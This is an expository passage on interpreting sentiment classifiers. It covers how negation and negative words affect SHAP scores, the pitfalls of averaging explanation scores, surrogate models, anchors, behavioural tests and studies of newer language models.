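They found a more specific pattern in negation. In negative reviews, writers put negations directly before positive words ("not clean", "not convincing") more often than they used any other combination of negation and sentiment word. In the reviews of research papers, negation came before a positive word about 20 times as often as before a negative one. This direct negation still accounts for only 11.3% of the positive words in negative reviews, so Aithal and Tan used BERT classifiers to judge whole sentences:

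| Sentences | Share classified as negative |
|---|---|
| All sentences in negative reviews | 73.1% |
| Sentences with positive words in negative reviews | 65.2% |
| Sentences with negation in negative reviews | 88.6% |
| Sentences with negation in positive reviews | 44.7% |

In negative reviews, most sentences with a positive word were still negative, although the share was only 56.1% for the IMDB film reviews. It therefore makes sense for a classifier trained on such text to treat positive words as weak evidence and "not" as a sign of negative sentiment. But the figures are somewhat circular, because they come from sentiment classifiers that may themselves give more weight to negative words.

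Negation also affects positive and negative words differently. According to Taboada, Trnavac and Goddard, in *On being negative*, a negated positive word is negative, but a negated negative word is usually neutral. They cite a study of film reviews in which "good" was common in mildly positive reviews, while "not good" was common in very negative ones.

The earlier two-word calculation shows how this affects scores. Alone, "good" raised the probability by 0.40 and "bad" lowered it by 0.40. In "not good", the SHAP score of "good" shrank to +0.075. If "not bad" is neutral, with a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.80, "bad" scores −0.15, so it keeps twice as much of its effect as "good" does. Since writers also negate positive words more often, negation could leave positive adjectives with many more scores near zero, which is the pattern behind the stricter limit for negative adjectives.

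Word frequency could also explain a difference between positive and negative words. In the film-review rules, positive words make up 20.5% of all occurrences and negative words 10.1%. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, found that people use positive words more often in English, German and Spanish, and that negative words carry more information, which roughly means they are harder to predict from context. A rare word isn't necessarily a good indicator of sentiment, but a common one such as "good" has more chances to appear in both positive and negative reviews.

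Positive and negative film reviews differ most in their negative words. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) compared all the positive reviews in a collection with all the negative ones, using several dictionaries that give each word a sentiment score. For every dictionary, the largest part of the difference came from positive reviews containing fewer negative words, and "bad" was the most important word wherever the dictionary included it. The comparison used no neural network, so at least part of the asymmetry between negative and positive words could come from the text that classifiers learn from.

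Of these explanations, negation accounts most directly for the group of positive adjectives with scores near zero, but nobody has shown that it caused the pattern in the RoBERTa classifier. One could test this by writing ExSum rules for positive and negative adjectives that are equally common and strong, using only sentences without negation. If negative adjectives still had the stricter limit, frequency and negation would not be enough to explain the pattern.

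### Negative words in newer language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report several negative tendencies in language models, though most concern labels, answers or internal states rather than word scores. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* comes closest to the film-review case. It reports that when a review mixed good and bad points without a clear overall verdict, the models tended to give more weight to the negative expressions. The paper describes this as a pattern in the errors and doesn't measure its size.

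*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) gives an example from much newer models. On film reviews, the models agreed with human labels in 92.25% to 95.25% of cases, and most disagreements involved sentences with both positive and negative elements. A person had labelled "light, cute and forgettable" positive, but glm-5.1 and gpt-5.4-mini labelled it negative. In its generated explanation, glm-5.1 said that "forgettable" outweighed the mild praise. A model's explanation may not match the process that produced its decision, and one phrase can't establish that negative words generally count for more. Establishing that would take a direct test with many reviews that balance positive and negative words.

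When language models answer questions about sentiment, the wording of the answer options can make them appear to favour negative sentiment. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged 23.2% of texts positive when "Yes" meant positive and 59.3% when "No" did. Much of the apparent negativity was a preference for the word "No", although a fitted model also showed a separate lean towards negative judgements. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) likewise found that the format of a yes-or-no question influenced models more than the meaning of the negative answer. RoBERTa with two output categories does not answer "Yes" or "No", so these results neither support nor undermine the ExSum finding.

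In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) looked for a difference in how three small language models process negative and positive sentences. The models were given sentences such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today", a version with "accepted", and a neutral version about receiving an email. Venkatesh copied each model's internal state from the emotional sentence into its processing of the neutral one, one layer at a time, and recorded which layer changed the response most. That layer was 14% to 27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" are distinctive enough for a model to react to them without much context.

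Bad news did not consistently have a stronger or more reliable effect than good news. It moved the response in the right direction more often in two of the models (88% against 79%, and 95% against 89%) but less often in the third (86% against 92%). Its effect was also larger in the first two models and smaller in the third. These sizes are hard to compare, because the words counted as a negative response included neutral ones such as "okay", "noted" and "fine", while those counted as positive were as strong as "thrilled" and "fantastic".

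*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a different order when it measured how easily 50 positive and 87 negative emotion words could be read from a model's internal state at each layer. Positive words became readable first in four of the six models tested, even when words were matched on frequency. By the last layer, negative words were more readable in all six. The analysis was exploratory, and a word that can be read from a model's internal state may not affect the output, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

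The largest reported difference is in *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a language model's later judgements. When compared on the same items, a history of mostly negative judgements shifted later ones 1.52 times as much as a mostly positive history did. But a balanced history also shifted judgements in the negative direction. Relative to a fresh start, the average shift was −0.101 after a balanced history, −0.113 after a negative one and +0.053 after a positive one. Compared with a balanced history instead, the negative history adds only −0.012 and the positive history adds +0.154. These subtractions are rough because the averages cover partly different items, but which side appears stronger depends on the baseline.

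## What averages and simple imitation models show and hide

Few people write rules by hand as Zhou and colleagues did. To describe the whole classifier from single explanations, people usually score every word in many texts, combine each word's scores into one number, and rank the words by it. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten people who build machine-learning models. All ten used such rankings, although some knew the rankings could mislead.

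A ranking draws on many texts, so it avoids generalising from one review. What it shows depends on how it combines the scores.

### Three ways to combine a word's scores

If word *j* occurs in *n*ⱼ texts and has the score *W*ᵢⱼ in text *i*, the common choices are the signed mean, the absolute mean and the sum of absolute scores:

$$\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i W_{ij}\qquad\quad \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i |W_{ij}|\qquad\quad \sum_i |W_{ij}|$$

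In the earlier two-word calculation, "not" scored +0.30 in "not bad" and −0.425 in "not good". Its signed mean of −0.06 makes it look nearly irrelevant, while its absolute mean of 0.36 makes it look important. Neither mean shows that the word's effect changes sign depending on the word that follows.

The signed mean also depends on which phrases the collection happens to contain. For the same classifier, the mean for "not" is −0.28 if four out of five occurrences are in phrases like "not good", and zero if 59% are in phrases like "not bad". A signed mean works better for a word that usually moves the score in the same direction. In the RoBERTa film-review classifier, about nine in ten negation words scored negative, so a negative mean would give the right direction for most of them. But a reader can't tell from the mean alone whether a word's direction is steady.

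The standard SHAP software averages the absolute values of a word's scores by default. This keeps positive and negative scores from canceling out, but it gives the same value to a word that always scores +0.35 and one that always scores −0.35.

The sum of absolute scores is the absolute mean multiplied by the number of occurrences, so it favours common words. An invented collection shows how much the choice matters:

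| Word | Occurrences | Scores | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | half +0.02, half −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 20 |
| not | 40 | half +0.30, half −0.425 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 14.5 |
| memorable | 10 | all +0.35 | +0.35 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| lighthouse | 1 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The sum puts "the" first, although it hardly affects any single review. Both means put "lighthouse" first on the strength of one review.

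### Common words and rare words

LIME's submodular pick measures each word's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute scores. The root doesn't change the order of the words, so this formula favours common words just as the sum does. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) compared it with the absolute mean and with a third measure, which lowers the importance of words that matter in several categories.

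For the third measure, they first calculate the word's LIME importance separately for the texts that the classifier put in each category *c*, and convert the results into shares *p*. They then measure how evenly the shares are spread, using the entropy *H*, and reduce the word's overall importance *I* accordingly:

$$H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}\qquad\quad I^{H}_j=\Bigl(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\Bigr)\,I_j$$

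A word that matters in only one category keeps its full importance, while the importance of the most evenly spread word drops to zero. This helps remove words like "the", but it would also remove "not". In the invented collection, suppose the classifier gives a positive label to the 20 texts where "not" scores +0.30 and a negative label to the 20 where it scores −0.425. The importance of "not" is then split 46% to 54% between the two categories. If other words range from completely one-sided to perfectly even, "not" keeps only about 0.5% of its importance. The measure therefore treats a word whose effect depends on context much like a word with no effect.

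To test the rankings, van der Linden and colleagues removed words from each text in order of global importance and recorded how far the probability of the predicted category fell. With *xᵏ* for the text after *k* removals, the result for up to *K* removals is the average over all texts of

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(f(x)-f(x^{k})\bigr)$$

A good ranking puts the influential words first, so removing words in that order makes the predicted probability fall early. The two classifiers were an LSTM that judged the sentiment of sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp with 85% accuracy, and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 subjects with about 75% accuracy.

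Removing words in the order given by LIME's importance formula was only slightly better than removing them at random, and the first words removed had no more effect than average. The other two measures did clearly better, with the absolute mean slightly ahead for sentiment and the entropy-weighted measure ahead for the newsgroups. The newsgroups cover 20 subjects, and a word can matter greatly for one and hardly at all for the rest, which lowers its mean.

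This test measures how strongly a word affects the prediction, but not in which direction. In the two-word example, removing "not" from "not bad" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.10. Removing it from "not good" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.85 to 0.10. A ranking that puts "not" first therefore does well on the test, even though it doesn't show that "not" pushes the prediction toward "positive" in one phrase and toward "negative" in the other.

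### Choosing a short list of words

In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) looked for the 20 words that matter most to a classifier by counting anchors instead of averaging scores. Here, a single word is an anchor in a text if the classifier nearly always keeps its decision when a language model replaces other words at random.

For each word and category, *A*⁺ is the number of times the word was an anchor and *A*⁻ the number of times it wasn't. The counterpart of LIME's formula is √*A*⁺, and the counterpart of the absolute mean is *A*⁺/(*A*⁺ + *A*⁻). Mor and colleagues add a third score, derived from a simple probability model in which a detected anchor is genuine with probability α:

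$$\tilde q=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^{+}}{\sum A^{+}}-\Bigl(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Bigr)\frac{A^{-}}{\sum A^{-}}$$

They set α to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. In this invented example there are 5,000 anchors and 100,000 non-anchors in total:

| Word | Anchor | Not an anchor | √*A*⁺ | Share of occurrences that are anchors | New score |
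|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 200 | 7,000 | 14.1 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| broke | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 50% | 3.9% |
| lighthouse | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.04% |

Only the new score ranks "broke" first. The scores differ in the same way on real data. For one category of toy reviews, the list based on the share of occurrences included words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", while the square root's list included "it", "the" and "to" along with more informative words. The new score's list included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste".

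In Mor and colleagues' removal test, the share of occurrences did worst, although the absolute mean had done best for sentiment in the earlier study. Van der Linden and colleagues had removed the highest-ranked words in each text, so every text lost some. Mor and colleagues removed only the words on the global list, so texts without any of them stayed the same. Removing words that each occur only once changes hardly any texts, however much each word matters where it occurs. An average may therefore rank the words within a text well but still summarize the classifier poorly.

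The new score did about as well as the square root in this test, so the main argument for it is that its lists make more sense to a reader. Mor and colleagues also checked that the words on their lists affected the classifier. Adding the sentence "It is just a small item" to toy reviews of the opposite category lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%. With "usual" in place of "small", accuracy fell by 8%.

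Computing time is another obstacle, because explanation methods have to analyse every word of every text. The original anchor software took almost two days for 10,000 documents, and better code reduced this to a little over an hour. Mor and colleagues then made the search up to 30 times faster. Their program keeps a list of the best candidates and skips any word that couldn't reach the list even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors. It also tries fewer replacement words and accepts less certainty about each anchor. About 80% of the words it selected were the same as without the shortcuts.

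The program leaves out stop words because Mor and colleagues consider them uninformative. This shortcut is riskier for sentiment: when stop words were included, "not" and "but" were at the top of the new score's list for the toy reviews.

### What the full set of scores adds

A chart of all of a word's scores keeps the information that a single number loses. Four invented words show why:

| Word | Scores | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Range |
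|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | half +0.30, half −0.425 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.725 |
| dreadful | all −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| twist | half 0, half +0.725 | +0.36 | 0.36 | 0.725 |
| plot | all −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

"Not" has the same signed mean as "plot", the same absolute mean as "dreadful" and "twist", and the same range as "twist". A chart of the scores would distinguish all four words, and only "not" would have a cluster on each side of zero. The chart wouldn't explain the clusters, so someone would still have to read sentences from both and notice which words follow "not". A chart also doesn't help with a word like "lighthouse", which has only one score.

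Thousands of words are too many to chart and study one by one, so Okeson and colleagues suggest ranking features by several statistics and looking for features whose ranks differ. Besides the absolute mean, they used the range, the range without the top and bottom 5% of scores, and the share of cases in which a feature is among the three most influential.

The tests on tabular data included a model that predicts from US census records whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by absolute mean but second by range, because a few people had extreme values. Capital gain had a higher absolute mean than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

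Seven of the ten interviewees then described a model twice, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. As intended, the additional rankings made them less certain that they understood the model, and several used disagreements among the rankings to decide what to investigate. They also worried about the time this would take. Charts of every feature's scores had been available from the start but had not prevented overconfidence. With seven participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how common these reactions are.

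### Averaging within groups

If a word's effect depends on its context, one can average its scores separately for each context, but it is hard to know which contexts to separate. For "not", separate averages would recover exactly +0.30 for phrases like "not bad" and −0.425 for phrases like "not good".

The classifier that compares pairs of questions has no such groups. For this classifier, the ranges that Zhou and colleagues built around each word's average score were right for only about 69% of all word occurrences in new questions, counting words without a range as failures. Their eleven hand-written rules were right for 90%. Several of those rules separate words that also appear in the other question from words that don't, while a single average mixes the two.

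In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested grouping on classifiers that detect whether a customer's messages come from a person or a chatbot. They grouped words by the purpose of the part of the message they appeared in, such as stating a preferred hotel area, and ranked the words within each group. They combined the scores with Mor and colleagues' measure and with another that compares word frequencies, so the results were not plain averages.

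For each message, the researchers removed the top words from the rankings for the kinds of statement it contained. This changed the classifier's output more than removing the top words from one global ranking, in every combination of dataset, category and measure. Part of the advantage may come from choosing words more likely to occur in the message, since removing a word that isn't there has no effect. The finding therefore supports grouped rankings as a guide to individual predictions, but it doesn't establish that words have different effects in different kinds of statement.

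When nobody knows the right groups in advance, a program can look for them. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) cluster explanations that rank the features similarly and describe each cluster by its most central explanation. They tested this on 2,000 artificial cases. Only feature A was useful in half of them, and only feature B in the other half. The program found one cluster of 953 cases in which A had 93% of the importance and another of 1,047 in which B had 95%. A single average would have given each feature about half the importance, which is wrong for nearly every case.

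This method is harder to apply to sentiment because it assumes that every feature appears in every explanation, whereas two reviews may share few words. It also discards the signs before clustering, so it could put "not bad" and "not good" in the same group.

### When a signed average points the wrong way

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared averages with individual scores for internal features, not words, in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts the model's internal state into a list of 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any one sentence. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a simple neural network, to recognise sentiment from these features, and calculated SHAP scores for both.

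They then switched off features in GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table shows how well the SHAP scores matched these effects in 100 film-review sentences, counting only features that were active in the sentence. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match in rank order.

| What the scores should match | Classifier | Sentence's own scores | Signed mean over 2,000 sentences |
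|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | Linear | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction of the effect | Neural network | +0.09 | −0.44 |
| Strength of the effect | Linear | +0.20 | +0.29 |
| Strength of the effect | Neural network | +0.08 | +0.37 |

The signed mean tended to get the direction wrong. It was a better indicator of strength than the individual scores for the neural network, but the difference for the linear classifier could be due to chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, although the individual scores were also weak indicators of it.

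Part of the loss may come from the baseline. SHAP filled in missing features here with values from other sentences in the same collection, so even an inactive feature gets a score. Suppose a feature is either on or off, has a weight of *w* in a linear classifier, and is on in a share *p* of sentences. It scores *w*(1 − *p*) when it is on and −*wp* when it is off, so its average over all sentences is

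$$p\cdot w(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot(-wp)=0$$

The signed mean is zero whatever the weight. In practice it differs slightly from zero because the scored sentences and the baseline sentences are different samples, so its sign depends largely on chance. Exact SHAP scores also average to zero for any model, because swapping a sentence with the one that fills its gaps reverses every score. All 100 test sentences used the same set of averages, so one unlucky sample could have affected all of them.

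Word scores that use a mask as the baseline don't cancel in this way, because only words present in the text get a score. Their signed mean can mislead instead because of reversals like the one with "not". Anyone averaging SHAP scores still needs to check which baseline the software used and whether the average includes texts without the word.

### Student models

Another way to describe a whole classifier is to train a simple model to imitate it. The simple model is the student, also called a surrogate or global explainer, and people can read it directly. For a sentiment classifier, training could work like this:

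1. Collect many reviews and run the classifier on each.
2. Store the classifier's answers. These replace the human labels, so the student learns the classifier's mistakes too.
3. Fit a simple model to the answers, such as a bag-of-words logistic regression with one weight per word, or a small decision tree.
4. Run both models on new reviews and count how often they give the same answer.

The result of the last step is the agreement, or fidelity. For a classifier *f* and a student *g* that both output a label, it is

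$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\bigr]$$

Agreement differs from accuracy, which compares a model's answers with the human labels. But two accurate models must often agree, even if they work differently. If the classifier is right on 95% of reviews and the student on 85%, they agree on at least 80%. Agreement also depends on the mix of reviews. If the classifier calls 90% of them positive, a student that ignores the text and always answers "positive" will agree with it 90% of the time.

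A student can also agree with the classifier on most texts and still always get certain phrases wrong. In the two-word example, the classifier judges "bad" and "not good" negative, and "good" and "not bad" positive. No student that adds up one weight per word can match all four, because "not" would need a positive weight to make "not bad" positive and a negative weight to make "not good" negative.

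Suppose 40 of 1,000 new reviews depend on such phrases. A student that agrees with the classifier on 931 of the other 960 but on only 10 of these 40 has an overall agreement of 94.1%. Reporting agreement separately for reviews with negation would reveal the problem, because it would be only 25%. Much like a signed mean, the student's weight for "not" balances the different kinds of phrases according to how often each occurred in training.

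A more flexible student, such as a decision tree, can do better by first checking whether "not" comes directly before "bad" and then treating the phrase separately. But each such exception adds branches, and a tree that covered them all would be hard to read. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) warns that a student may leave out important subtleties if the classifier's behaviour is too complex for it, and Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point about interactions between features.

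Even perfect agreement on a set of reviews doesn't prove that the student uses the same words as the classifier. If "dull" and "lifeless" always occur together in those reviews, a student that relies on "dull" can perfectly imitate a classifier that relies on "lifeless". The difference appears only when a review contains one word without the other.

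## Testing the classifier directly and stating where a rule applies

Anyone can test whether a classifier relies on "dull" or "lifeless" by running it on a review that contains only one of those words. These checks use the classifier's answers instead of word scores, so they avoid having to divide credit among the words. Their results depend on which texts someone chooses.

### Searching for an anchor

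The earlier example of an anchor was {"not", "bad"}, which almost always kept the LSTM's prediction on "This movie is not bad" positive while the other words varied. To test a set of words *A*, a program makes many copies of the sentence *x* that keep those words and randomly replace others. The precision of *A* is the share of copies that get the same label as the original:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D(z\mid A)}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\bigr]$$

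Here *f* returns the label, *z* is an altered copy, and *D* is the procedure that generates the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95.

The whole sentence always meets this requirement, because then nothing changes, but such an anchor would apply to almost no other text. The program therefore looks for the precise set with the greatest anchor coverage, which is the share of copies that contain all of its words when the program holds none of them fixed:

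$$\mathrm{cov}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\bigl[z\text{ contains every word in }A\bigr]$$

A sentence of five different words has 31 possible sets, and one of 20 has more than a million. Instead of trying them all, the program builds sets up word by word:

1. It starts with the empty set, which applies to every copy.
2. It adds each word of the sentence in turn, which gives five candidates in the first round.
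3. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the classifier on altered copies. To save time, it keeps sampling only the current leader and the rival that could still turn out to be better, until the uncertainty between them is small enough.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and extends each by another word. Keeping only one would make an early mistake irreversible.
5. It accepts a candidate as an anchor once it is confident that the precision exceeds 0.95. Of the anchors it finds, it returns the one with the greatest coverage.

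Suppose the classifier labels 45% of the copies positive with only "not" fixed, 15% with only "bad" fixed, and 97% with both fixed. The search would then return {"not", "bad"} as the anchor. This anchor doesn't show how the classifier treats sentences with only one of the two words.

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated readers who apply an explanation of one case to new cases, using tabular data on income, rearrest and loans. Readers with an anchor answered only when the anchor applied, and they were right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the data and model. Readers who applied a LIME explanation to every case were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. But a single anchor applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of the new cases, so most of the improvement came from not answering when the anchor didn't apply.

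### Two meanings of coverage

In ExSum, a rule's coverage is the share of word occurrences in real reviews that the rule applies to, whereas an anchor's coverage is the share of altered copies of one sentence that contain the anchor's words. If each word has a one-half chance of being kept in a copy, the anchor {"not", "bad"} has a coverage of 25%, however often real reviews contain both words.

The definition of coverage also varies within the literature on anchors. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) define it as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor. This is closer to rule coverage, but it still counts documents instead of word occurrences.

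Precision is also measured only on altered copies of one text. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) studies a global version that averages the local measure over randomly drawn inputs. In the paper's loan example, income alone may explain one applicant's rejection, but predicting decisions across all applicants may require both income and debt.

An average of this kind can hide the effect of negation. Suppose a classifier judges "good" and "not bad" positive and "bad" and "not good" negative. Suppose also that "good" and "bad" are equally common and that one phrase in ten contains "not", whichever word follows. As an explanation for the label of "not bad", the word "bad" has a local precision of 10%, because only one in ten phrases containing "bad" is judged positive. For "bad" without "not", the precision is 90%. The global average is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 ×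 10% = 82%, which seems high even though the sentiment word alone is nearly useless for predicting the labels of negated phrases.

### Where anchors become unreliable

Predictions close to the boundary between two categories need very specific anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model rated 57% likely to earn more than $50,000. His anchor contained nine of the 12 facts about him, including his age group, race and occupation. It showed that almost any change would alter the prediction, but it applied to hardly anyone else. The researchers suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases, although readers could still generalise from it incorrectly.

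Two anchors can also conflict. "The acting was not bad, but the plot was not good" contains {"not", "bad"}, an anchor for "positive", and {"not", "good"}, an anchor for "negative". Ribeiro and colleagues expect conflicts to be rare because every anchor has high precision. But copies of "This movie is not bad" would rarely contain "not good" as well, so high precision on those copies is weak evidence about a sentence with both.

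The choice of replacement words also matters. The original paper describes replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech, which keeps the sentences coherent. In February 2023, Lopardo and colleagues found that the public software instead replaced each word outside the anchor with "UNK" half the time by default. This produces meaningless sentences that can mislead a classifier. With this default, the program also never tests "not bad" beside a newly inserted word such as "boring". The software could instead use replacements from BERT.

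Lopardo and colleagues analysed the method mathematically for classifiers that use TF-IDF values. One of their examples is a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is correctly {"very", "good"}. But suppose a review contains "good" once and "very" *m* times. With only "good" fixed, a copy loses every "very" with a probability of 1/2ᵐ, so the precision of {"good"} is

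$$1-\frac{1}{2^m}$$

{"good"} reaches 93.75% with four occurrences of "very" and 96.9% with five, which passes the 95% threshold, so "very" disappears from the explanation. The default software did this in most of 100 runs. A reader would conclude that "good" is enough for a positive label, although the classifier would reject any review without "very".

For linear classifiers, the theory predicts that anchors contain the words with the largest products of coefficient and rarity. Lopardo and colleagues compared the predicted anchors with the software's output for logistic regression on Yelp reviews. They measured overlap as the number of words in both anchors divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.35 for all reviews the classifier labelled positive, but 0.80 for those it gave a probability below 0.75. When the classifier is very confident, many short sets of words are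 precise enough, and the software selects one more or less at random. A glowing review might therefore have {"memorable"} as its anchor in one run and {"superb"} in the next. Results were broadly similar for neural networks trained on TF-IDF values, but the analysis doesn't cover models such as RoBERTa that use word order.

### Writing the test sentences in advance

An anchor starts from an existing text. Behavioural tests start from an expectation about the classifier, such as that it understands negation, and use sentences written to check it. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a framework called CheckList with three types of test:

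- A **minimum functionality test** uses simple sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which shouldn't be negative.
- An **invariance test** makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the prediction one way or not at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message, for example, shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

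Templates supply the sentences. "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with five negations, four verbs and ten things gives 200 sentences.

The researchers tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the SST-2 film reviews. The table shows failure rates for some of the tests. The researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so these are not typical error rates.

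| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" shouldn't be negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" shouldn't be negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" should be negative | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
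| Adding praise shouldn't make sentiment clearly less positive | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Adding an insult shouldn't make sentiment clearly more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

The last two rows come closest to testing whether positive words generally push the classifier towards "positive". Adding a phrase such as "You are extraordinary" to tweets about airlines lowered RoBERTa's sentiment score by more than 0.1 in about one case in ten. RoBERTa failed on only 0.2% of short sentences with a single strong adjective. The surrounding text therefore seems to matter, although tweets also differ from the film reviews the model was trained on.

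RoBERTa handled 97.4% of the "not poor" sentences acceptably. Someone who knew only the rule from ExSum, that negation words nearly always had negative scores, might have expected those sentences to come out negative. The comparison is loose because the two studies trained separate RoBERTa models. Still, a rule that accurately describes word scores in ordinary reviews can be a poor guide to a model's answers on a particular kind of sentence.

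### Negation and mixed reviews in newer models

The commercial failure rates describe services that are now about seven years old, but recent language models still have trouble with negation in other tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ordinary questions and negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. The six open models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in.

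These questions are odd, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. Sentiment classification also has only two possible answers, so ruling out one leaves only the other. The failure rates therefore can't be applied to reviews.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were nearly perfect on prompts without negation and significantly worse on prompts with it. Their internal calculations did respond to the negation, but this often didn't change the answer. Likewise, "not" could have a large score in a sentence that a sentiment classifier still gets wrong.

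There is more direct evidence about mixed reviews. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested three large language models and mDeBERTa, a smaller model of BERT's general type, on 250 positive and 250 negative Amazon reviews in each of two languages. The table shows the share of reviews each model classified correctly.

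| Model | French, positive | French, negative | Japanese, positive | Japanese, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| mDeBERTa | 92.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 84.4% |

In French, the large models each misjudged 14 to 21 positive reviews but only two negative ones. Between 67% and 79% of the misjudged positive reviews contained words such as "mais" ("but") or "malheureusement" ("unfortunately"). Rajiv and colleagues suggest that the models gave explicit negative words too much weight, but they don't report how often such words appeared in the positive reviews the models got right, and "mais" is very common. The correct labels came from star ratings, so a four-star review that mostly lists complaints counted as positive, and some of the errors may be reasonable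 readings of the text.

In Japanese, the large models showed no significant gap, and mDeBERTa missed more negative reviews than positive ones. Nearly all of those missed negative reviews softened their criticism or began with praise. Whether negative words outweigh positive ones seems to depend on the model, the language and the way people criticise, and these factors are not constant across real reviews.

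### A test of whether negative words win

A template can hold the rest of the sentence constant while the sentiment words vary. For example, 20 positive and 20 negative adjectives that people rate as equally strong can be paired in the sentence "The acting was X but the plot was Y". Using each of the 400 positive-negative pairs in both orders gives 800 sentences. If neither kind of word has an advantage, the classifier should label about half of them negative.

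Suppose the classifier labels 92% of texts negative when the negative adjective comes last and 48% when it comes first. The table compares these invented results with those of two simpler classifiers.

| Classifier | Negative word first | Negative word last | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented result | 48% | 92% | 70% | 44 points |
| Only order matters | 28% | 72% | 50% | 44 points |
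| Only the kind of word matters | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The average of 70% is 20 points above an even split, and those 20 points are the effect of the words themselves. The 44-point difference is the effect of their order. Someone who tested only sentences that end with the negative adjective would report that negative words outweigh positive ones 92% of the time and miss that part of that figure is due to their position.

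Percentages also compress differences near 0% and 100%, so it is better to record the classifier's probabilities as well as its labels. With the probabilities, a tester can look for other causes of the apparent word effect.

The classifier may lean towards "negative" even when a sentence has no sentiment words. Suppose the log-odds of "positive" are −0.5 with two neutral adjectives. Replacing one with "superb" adds 2.0, and replacing the other with "dreadful" subtracts 2.5. If the effects simply add up, the mixed sentence should have log-odds of −0.5 + 2.0 − 2.5 = −1.0. Half of that comes from the starting lean and half from the stronger effect of "dreadful". If the actual value is −1.8, the remaining −0.8 is an interaction between the two words, which is dominance in Rozin and Royzman's sense. Counting only the predicted labels would not separate the starting lean, the difference in word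 strength and the interaction.

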